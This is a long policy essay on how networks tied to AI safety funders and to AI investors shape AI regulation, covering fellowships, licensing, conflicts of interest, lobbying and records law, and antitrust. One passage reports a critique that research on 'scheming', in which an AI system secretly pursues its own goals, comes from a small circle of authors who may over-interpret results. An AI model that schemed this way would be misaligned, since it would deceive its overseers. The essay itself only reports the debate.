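Working with people you already trust saves the time it takes to check a stranger. Alex Altair, an independent safety researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone familiar was "just so much easier" than assessing "a random person from the internet". Officials on a tight deadline have the same reason to call people they know, but they then skip a check that might have caught a mistake.

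A ready draft saves more time, because few congressional offices can write technical legislation on AI from scratch. RAND's Jeff Alstott was circulating his licensing plan in Congress by April 2023. By October, licensing was part of a legislative framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, though there is no public evidence that they used his text.

Staff placed in government by a network can turn its arguments into draft legislation without anyone arranging a meeting. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Open Philanthropy said on a web page that its fellows would help with "drafting legislation". Photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows inside a Senate forum on AI that was closed to journalists and the public, and the Senate Commerce Committee later hired its fellow full-time.

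These advantages seem to have gotten proposals onto the agenda faster than into law. After Alstott and others testified in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", but Congress passed no licensing law. The White House moved much faster, issuing its executive order in October, because it did not need a majority in Congress.

Stopping a proposal is usually easier than passing one. If a draft order needs approval from five officials, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, it has about a 33% chance of getting through. A well-connected supporter who raises one official's chance of agreeing to 95% increases the order's chance only to 39%, but an opponent who lowers it to 20% cuts the order's chance to 8%. If the opponent can persuade the president, who has to sign, the chance may fall to zero. The phone calls before Donald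 Trump cancelled the signing of an AI order in May 2026 are probably an example.

Private access is therefore more useful to the side that wants to keep current policy. In Washington, where Congress has passed few rules on AI, that side has mostly been the acceleration network. Where a legislature has already passed a rule, the rule's defenders have the same advantage over anyone who wants to repeal it.

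It is hard to say how much time these networks have saved, because ChatGPT pushed every government to move faster at the same time. Without these networks, governments may also get worse advice. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, argued that government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them, and hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. If an office loses its fellow and relies on a company's lobbyist instead, it will see a less representative sample of the evidence.

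### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many in the AI ethics community worry that attention to speculative future dangers distracts from the harm AI does now. In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debate assesses risk, quotes the editorial to dispute it. Roytburg and Miller call this worry "deferred justice", in which fairness for marginalised groups must wait until someone deals with a speculative danger.

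Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

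Participants then rated whether AI could cause each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be. The table shows the effect of reading about existential risks, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
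| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | Not measured | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | Not measured | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it and, if anything, slightly more capable of causing immediate harm too. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Only one result supports the distraction charge, the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, a more careful claim than the one in their title.

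The results may not apply to legislators, because a Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. A survey participant can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias. But if a committee holds ten hearings on AI and gives three to extinction, seven remain for everything else, however concerned its members are about discrimination.

But the total number of hearings can also change. If the committee would have held only six hearings on AI without the alarm about extinction, the alarm led to one more hearing on present harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian's fear that Congress would give AI only "one shot" of attention assumes that the total is fixed. Researchers could test that assumption by counting hearings, bills and staff hours before and after 2023, but not by surveying the public. The experiments also measured how people reacted to reading five headlines once,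 whereas some congressional offices have had a fellow working alongside their staff for a year.

Governments' actions so far give a mixed picture. Joe Biden's 2023 order covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as catastrophic risks. In 2025 British ministers told their AI institute to leave out bias, but the reason they gave was to make room for crime and national security, not extinction.

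A related complaint is about money. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, points out in a position paper that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. This money crowded out work on present harms only if some of it would otherwise have gone there. That seems unlikely for most of it, since a funder worried about human extinction would probably have turned to pandemics or nuclear war instead. Crowding out is more plausible for researchers' careers, because a computer science student who joins a safety fellowship might well have studied bias otherwise.

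Critics of the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism made the same accusation against the other side of the debate, telling Forlini that the attacks distracted from growing public concern about AI.

### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Deborah Raji argues that licensing risks capture, in which policy serves the companies it is supposed to govern. She told Politico in 2023 that only "a subset of companies" could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench existing monopolies. Much of the cost of a licence is the same for every applicant. If a licence cost $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend all of it.

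Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would create "unique hurdles and costs" for companies that already had vast resources. He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because their less dangerous systems would need no licence. Many AI experts rejected this, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

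How licensing affects start-ups depends largely on the threshold. If a licence is compulsory only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, most start-ups never need one. But a start-up that tries to catch up with OpenAI needs one as soon as it becomes a serious rival. Levine is therefore probably right about companies that stay small, and Raji about those that want to compete at the frontier. A fixed threshold also covers more companies every year, because computing power gets cheaper.

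The largest companies did not campaign together for licensing, though they should have if it would benefit them so much. Sam Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023, but Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners", which is close to Raji's objection. In 2024 OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the largest models, which the governor vetoed. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly argued against a national regulator in August 2026.

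Anthropic has supported some binding rules, including SB 53, a 2025 California law that makes leading developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, explains that the company's approval gives such laws "industry cover", since officials reason that a proposal cannot be too extreme if an AI company accepts it. Baeza Garcia reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, that Dario Amodei had also given money to a campaign group that favours AI safeguards.

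Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with both sincere concern and a mild form of regulatory capture. Anthropic was already publishing safety plans, so the law required little new work from it and made its competitors publish them too. One way to tell the two explanations apart would be to look for a rule that Anthropic supported even though it hurt Anthropic more than its rivals.

Companies can also capture policy by preventing rules. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a critical survey of the venture capital firm's investments, Johnston (2026) reports that the firm helped launch a $100 million political fund, saw former partners take important government posts, and successfully pushed for an executive order meant to undermine state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that those laws could restrict. Meta's chief executive drafted the White House accord of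 September 2026, which lets its signatories hire their own auditors. The accord is a better example of companies shaping their own oversight than licensing, because licensing never became law.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that David Sacks wants the courts to discipline AI companies through product liability, without an approval regime. Constantin adds that Europe has already chosen this course, with strict rules that start on 9 December 2026. Liability avoids Raji's problem, because a start-up pays nothing until its product hurts someone. It works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its own value.

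### How closed are these circles?

Insularity can distort policy even if everyone is honest and nobody stands to gain. An official who consults five experts from one circle may mistake a view they all took from the same source for five independent opinions.

The best measurements come from Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, leaving 6,442 papers. They then mapped the co-authorship ties among the 4,564 researchers with at least two of these papers.

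Overall, 83.1% of co-author ties were within one camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. These are lower because a tie between the camps lowers both camps' figures but is counted only once in the overall total. The separation is greater than chance would produce. Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs of researchers within five co-author steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

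The paper's best-known result is weaker than it sounds. According to its summary, 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the links between the camps. But the detailed results are about authors, not papers, and show that 88.1% of the shortest chains between the camps pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect the whole co-authorship network, so most of this concentration has little to do with the split between safety and ethics.

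The camps are also less separate than the 83% suggests, because 51% of the authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the topics of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, and safety papers more with risks from future capabilities. But concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. People who never write together may still give a minister similar advice on those subjects.

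Co-authorship is therefore a rough guide to what governments hear. Officials rely heavily on testimony, briefings and think tank reports, and the sample included none of these. Researchers who would never write a paper together can testify at the same hearing. Raji attended one of the Senate's AI forums in September 2023, so at least one prominent critic of the safety network had access to the senators its fellows were advising. Witness lists, visitor logs and the sources cited in government documents would be more direct evidence.

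The method is even less useful for the acceleration network, because investors seldom publish at conferences. A study of 300 people's private messages might find that the chats around Marc Andreessen are just as insular, but outsiders don't have that data.

Transformer reports that funders and researchers in the safety network often live and work in the same few buildings, and that one friend or partner may work for an AI company while the other works for a group that evaluates it. The article quotes a group of researchers who think this has affected the science. They warned that papers on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, come mostly from a small, overlapping set of authors who may over-interpret what they see. They compared this with research on ape language 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into their animals' behaviour.

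The same article explains why researchers put up with insularity. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and compared this to a three-year delay in other fields. Slow outside review could make good advice arrive too late if dangerous systems are close, but if they are further away, there is time for review, and skipping it mostly leaves mistakes uncorrected. A network that is confident time is short therefore has a reason to avoid the checks that might reduce its confidence.

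Some criticism does get through. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the network paid for this account of its own faults.

### Who stands to gain?

A conflict of interest exists when someone who gives advice could profit from it, whether or not the possible profit affects the advice. It is a reason to check the adviser's claims more carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

Connor Williams (2026) wants AI companies to face more resistance. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on the day Anthropic went public, criticizes effective altruism as too close to the companies it worries about and too open to handing the future over to AI. Williams calls on humanists to take the lead instead.

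Many of the ties are real. In 2016, Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company, the year before Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. In 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Jason Matheny of RAND joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board in September 2023, around the time he was recommending licensing to Congress.

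Levine said that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and gave Open Philanthropy no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's position for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". These answers cover personal profit but not loyalty, since a director or trustee may want an organisation to succeed without owning any of it.

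Anthropic's IPO makes Williams's concern more serious. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, reported in August that share sales by AI companies might transform the movement's finances while it was still recovering from the collapse of FTX. A charity that expects a gift of Anthropic shares worth $10 million would lose $3 million if a strict new law cut the share price by 30%. It might still campaign for that law, but it would have a new reason to hesitate. Moskovitz reduced his conflict of interest by moving his stake to a nonprofit, but the nonprofit holding the shares still gains when they rise.

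In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) makes the opposite accusation, that Anthropic's allies back organisations warning the public about AI. The financial ties are plausible, because several of the safety network's main donors were early investors in Anthropic, but they don't establish whether those organisations serve the company.

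Some of them oppose Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, which received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, signed a public statement against the company on the eve of the flotation. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) objects that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". The next day, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on self-improving AI. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed, so that others would compete on safety.

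These attacks are hard to reconcile with a campaign run for Anthropic's benefit. But they came two months after Crozier's article, and we can't infer from them how every group funded by Anthropic's allies behaves.

Opponents of regulation have financial interests at least as direct. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, says in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that Sacks, who has extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency, steered policy to the industry's benefit. The report's title makes the group's opinion clear, and company records are better evidence. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found a Utah filing that names three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against "red tape" for AI. Two are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm that Sacks founded. The third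 appears to be a fundraiser close to Vice-President JD Vance.

Hashim published this in Transformer, so a funder on the other side of the debate helped pay for the reporting. The funder's motives matter less, though, because anyone can look up the filing.

How much credence an investor deserves depends partly on whether their proposal would help or hurt them financially. A halt to AI development would probably make Anthropic's shares less valuable, so an Anthropic investor who calls for one deserves some extra credence. The same investor deserves less if the proposal is to require a licence that Anthropic could easily obtain. An investor with a portfolio of AI start-ups who opposes approval rules would probably profit from their absence. The argument may still be correct, but the investor's sincerity is poor evidence for it.

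### Do policies outlast the people who arranged them?

Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, while Britain's AI institute survived a change of government. Small circles helped start both, so in this small sample, a policy's legal form is a better predictor of how long it lasts than the number of people behind it.

The two are connected, however, because a small circle without a majority often has to settle for an executive order. SB 53 took longer because it needed votes in California's legislature. But a president cannot revoke a state law, so Trump has had to work against such laws indirectly.

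The acceleration network has not yet faced the same test. Sacks gave up his post, but CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI in September 2026, when he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." An adviser who leaves office can keep most of his influence while the president who listens to him remains in power. Much of the administration's AI policy consists of executive orders and voluntary promises, so a president who listens to different people could reverse it in January 2029 as quickly as Trump reversed Biden's.

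Safety groups have started to look for wider support. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders endorsed a shared declaration on AI, along with labour unions and a conservative think tank. Its priorities include keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. These allies don't necessarily share the safety network's most extreme fears, and many have other reasons to dislike AI companies. A law passed with the support of such a coalition would be much harder to undo than Biden's order, but it might focus more on jobs and corporate power than on extinction.

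## Which rules make informal influence visible?

Outsiders can judge a network's effect on policy only if they can find out who talked to whom, and when. An invented case tests how much the law would reveal. The founder of an AI company texts a White House adviser at 11 p.m. and asks for a clause on outside testing to be cut from a draft executive order. A foundation pays the salary of the adviser's aide, who also dislikes the clause. By morning, the draft no longer contains the clause.

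### Advice from groups and from individuals

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to groups that the president or an agency sets up or controls to get outside advice. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, explain that such a committee must file a charter, have a fair balance of views and open its meetings to the public. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) also requires a week's notice of meetings and minutes that list who attended.

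None of this applies to the founder's text, because the rules exclude advice from individuals. They also exclude occasional meetings with small groups of experts, and meetings where an agency helps companies develop guidance for themselves. The talks that produced the White House accord in September 2026 look much like that kind of help. Committees that advise the director of national intelligence are also exempt from the Act if the director decides that national security requires it. Jay Clayton, who holds that post and leads Trump's AI task force, might therefore be able to consult a panel of outsiders in secret.

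The balance requirement is weak for presidential committees because the president's own order determines who should sit on them. The Revolving Door Project counted 12 industry executives and investors among the 13 members of the president's science council in July 2026.

### Who counts as a lobbyist

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbyist is someone who meets three conditions:

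- A client or employer pays them.
- They contact covered officials more than once.
- Lobbying takes up at least 20% of their time for that client over any three months.

A lobbying firm must register a client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying, and a company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying.

Text messages count as lobbying contacts, and all White House staff are covered officials. But a founder who works 60 hours a week would have to spend 12 of them on lobbying, or 156 hours a quarter, to qualify as a lobbyist. Thirty ten-minute calls to the White House take five hours. Preparation also counts, but few founders would come close to that threshold, and an unpaid friend of the president would never qualify. Most senior career civil servants are not covered officials, even if they draft the rules in question. Congressional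 fellows are covered, because the definition includes anyone who functions as an employee of a congressional office.

Even if the founder registered, the text would stay private. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, lists what lobbyists must report each quarter, including the client, the lobbyists' names, broad subject codes, the agencies and chambers they lobbied, and the money involved. They do not have to name the official or give the date of a conversation. GAO estimated that lobbyists could document the money for 94% of reports, but that 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' previous government jobs. The studies of former congressional aides found that ties from such jobs are valuable. The audit doesn't look for people who should have registered but never did.

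### Messages and records

Under the Presidential Records Act, White House staff who discuss official business on a personal account must copy the message to an official one within 20 days. An adviser who lets a founder's text disappear without copying it breaks this rule and destroys most of the evidence. A phone call leaves no record of what anyone said unless someone takes notes.

Saved messages can stay private for years. Freedom of information requests do not cover the president's closest advisers, and the public can start requesting presidential records only five years after a president leaves office, which for Trump's current term is January 2034 at the earliest. Texts to a Commerce Department official are more likely to become public because journalists can request them immediately, although agencies often withhold drafts and internal discussions.

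### Staff whom outsiders pay

Federal law generally bars outsiders from paying executive branch employees for their government work, so the foundation in the example would need an exception. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows universities, state governments and some nonprofits to lend staff to federal agencies, usually for up to two years. The two employers agree on who pays, and the borrowed staff must follow federal conflict-of-interest rules. Agencies do not routinely publish the agreements. The public learned the details of Ben Buchanan's arrangement with Georgetown University because a newspaper requested the documents.

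When a foundation funds a congressional fellowship, its tax return names the organisation that runs the fellowship, but not the fellow or the office where the fellow works. The return often becomes available more than a year later. Many fellowship programmes publish their placements, but they could stop doing so.

### David Sacks's investments and waivers

Another exception is for special government employees, a status meant for outside experts who work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365. Most have served on advisory boards, according to Public Citizen. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure* explains that they generally file confidential financial disclosures. Eight lawmakers noted in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025) that private employers may pay them for time they spend on government work. Sacks had this status as Trump's AI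 and crypto czar, and remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

Officials may not work on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. One ground for a waiver is that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect their work. Sacks received two waivers in March 2025, according to *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation. The crypto waiver, which The Lever quotes, covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, roughly rules for the whole industry rather than one company's contract.

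Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was Sacks's own. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the government's ethics office that his remaining stakes in digital asset companies were under 3.8% of his investments (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). For someone with $1 billion invested, 3.8% is still $38 million. Outsiders couldn't check the 3.8% figure because Sacks's disclosure form was not public.

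Axios (2025) reported that he was also selling AI holdings, including stakes in xAI and Meta. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers a "sham" and compared them to a presidential pardon given in advance.

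Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. The sales are well documented. His claim about the ethics office is harder to assess because, according to the crypto waiver, the office was consulted but the decision belonged to the White House. Trump had fired the office's director a month before the waiver. Sam Altman was among those who praised Sacks after the Times investigation, SpaceDaily reported, but Altman's company stood to gain from light regulation.

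The 130-day limit allows about two and a half days a week over a year. Craft said Sacks split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay within it, but the lawmakers could find no public count of his days. In March 2026 he said he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee and would join the president's science council, Reuters reported. An official told The Daily Signal that he was leaving the post, and the outlet noted that his 130 days were not consecutive. Two months later, he and others phoned Trump before the cancelled signing of the AI order. The law on advisory committees covers the council's meetings but not a member's private calls to the president.

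The documents show that Sacks had a financial interest in the policies he worked on, but not that it changed his advice, since he also argued for light regulation in public. The U.S. Senate's *S. 1196* (2025), a bill from Democratic senators, would enforce the 130-day limit, create a public database of certain special government employees and release some of their financial disclosures. With those records, outsiders could have checked how many days he worked and the 3.8% figure.

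### Britain and the European Union

British government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually every quarter, with a few words on each meeting's purpose. Ministers who discuss official business at a social event are supposed to report anything significant to their department. The lists do not include text messages. In 2020 David Cameron, a former prime minister, texted the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, on behalf of Greensill Capital, a finance company that employed him. Britain's registrar of lobbyists later concluded that Cameron had not needed to register, because he was an employee and the law covers only consultants who lobby for clients. An AI founder lobbying for their own company would also be exempt.

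Under government guidance, British ministers and officials should save significant business from private messaging apps to official systems. Freedom of information law covers such messages even on a personal phone, but only if they still exist. In 2022 the High Court declined to rule that ministers' use of disappearing messages was unlawful. Public inquiries have stronger powers, and the Covid-19 inquiry obtained large numbers of WhatsApp messages from ministers and advisers.

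The European Commission, Parliament and Council share a Transparency Register of lobbyists, including those employed directly by companies. European commissioners, their advisers and, since 2025, the Commission's managers may hold planned meetings with lobbyists only if the lobbyists are registered, and must publish those meetings. Spontaneous and purely social meetings are exempt. In May 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission because it had not credibly explained why it could not produce text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Pfizer's chief executive.

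If the same events happened in each place, with a minister or commissioner instead of the White House adviser, the public would learn roughly the following.

| Event | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder's text | Nothing before 2034, and nothing then if the adviser deleted it | Nothing, unless a request, leak or inquiry finds it | Nothing, unless someone requests it and the Commission kept it |
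| The aide's pay | The foundation's grant to a fellowship organisation | Possibly the secondment agreement, on request | The main funders of a registered nonprofit, but not necessarily the aide's pay |
| The overnight change | The final order only | The final policy only | The final proposal only |

Nothing in the published records would connect the three events. A researcher would need the dated drafts and the text to connect them, and those documents are the least likely to survive or become public.

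### Can rival companies agree to slow down?

Private conversations between competing companies also raise an antitrust problem. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on rivals who agree to produce less. AI companies can usually exchange findings about safety, but an agreement to delay better models looks more like a limit on output.

On 12 September 2026, the day Dario Amodei's essay appeared, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed his call for a slowdown. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for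 regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled safety.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the suit also points to a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A company may fall behind if it slows down alone, but may end up in court if it arranges for its rivals to slow down too.

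The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and four executives can publicly endorse the same idea without making one. If there was an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected the public from unsafe work.

Amodei's essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start giving the public confidence in their safety. The two positions are compatible. Each company can improve its own safeguards without permission, and an exemption matters most for agreements about pace. A Justice Department promise not to sue would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, so the companies would need protection in a statute.

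The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Joe Biden used for his AI order, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a government-approved voluntary agreement, but officials must supervise their meetings and keep a record. A similar exemption would make some private talks easier to trace. The lawsuit could also do so if it reaches the stage where plaintiffs can demand internal messages, as Musk's case against OpenAI did.

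### Improving the advice

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, said in a story carried by Michigan Public that he worried more about Sacks's judgement than about Sacks's conflicts of interest. Disclosure can't fix poor judgement, so some remedies address the advice itself.

One rule is to use an adversarial panel, in which people with opposing views examine the same evidence. Team B's objectives panel had members from only one side, so a fairer design would let each side choose its own members and make both state in advance what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with people who were worried about AI catastrophe and forecasters who were not. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. An official would not have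 got a consensus from this exercise, but would have learned that the disagreement survives careful argument.

Governments could also require someone to argue against each major proposal. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better ideas when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. An official who trusts Sacks should therefore invite an alignment researcher, and one who trusts Amodei should invite a well-informed sceptic. Real dissent did not stop Frederick Lindemann's bombing figures from influencing policy, so the rule should also make the official answer the objections in writing.

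Pooled funding would weaken the connection between a fellow and a particular donor. Coefficient Giving, Nvidia and others could pay into one fund, and an independent board could choose the fellows. Some evidence from medicine suggests that the source of money matters. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. This doesn't show that pooling would solve the problem. If one donor supplied 90% of the money, fellows would still know whom the programme depended on.

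Even Horizon's director wants permanent government experts, and they need not cost much. At the fellowship's standard rate of $147,000 a year, including benefits, Congress could employ 50 specialists for about $7.4 million a year, plus management costs. Congress used to have its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science for more than 20 years until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Its governing board had equal numbers from both parties. Britain recruited technical staff quickly for its AI Security Institute, though many came from AI companies and may want to go back.

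### The case for confidentiality

Officials may not admit that they don't understand a technology if voters can read the transcript. Scientists may hide their doubts, and a company has good reason not to describe a security flaw where attackers can learn about it. Chinese and Western researchers would probably say less about the dangers of their own countries' systems if all their remarks were public. Even the law on advisory committees allows closed meetings for certain reasons, though the committees must still keep minutes.

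There is some evidence from the US Federal Reserve on how publicity changes what people say. In 1993 the members of its interest-rate committee learned that verbatim transcripts of their meetings existed and would become public after five years. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that less experienced members then prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. The economists judged the overall effect to be positive. But unlike the committee, which had to keep meeting, a founder who dislikes a new rule on text messages can avoid it by phoning instead.

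Frankness depends mainly on keeping the content of a conversation private, so there is less reason to hide that it took place. The White House could publish a monthly log of contacts with AI executives and major funders about pending orders, listing only names, dates and subjects. It could release the messages years later. In the invented case, the log would show that the founder contacted the adviser the night before the clause disappeared. It would not show why, but a journalist would know which drafts to ask for. The log would need an exception for employees who report dangers inside their own companies, because being named could get them fired.
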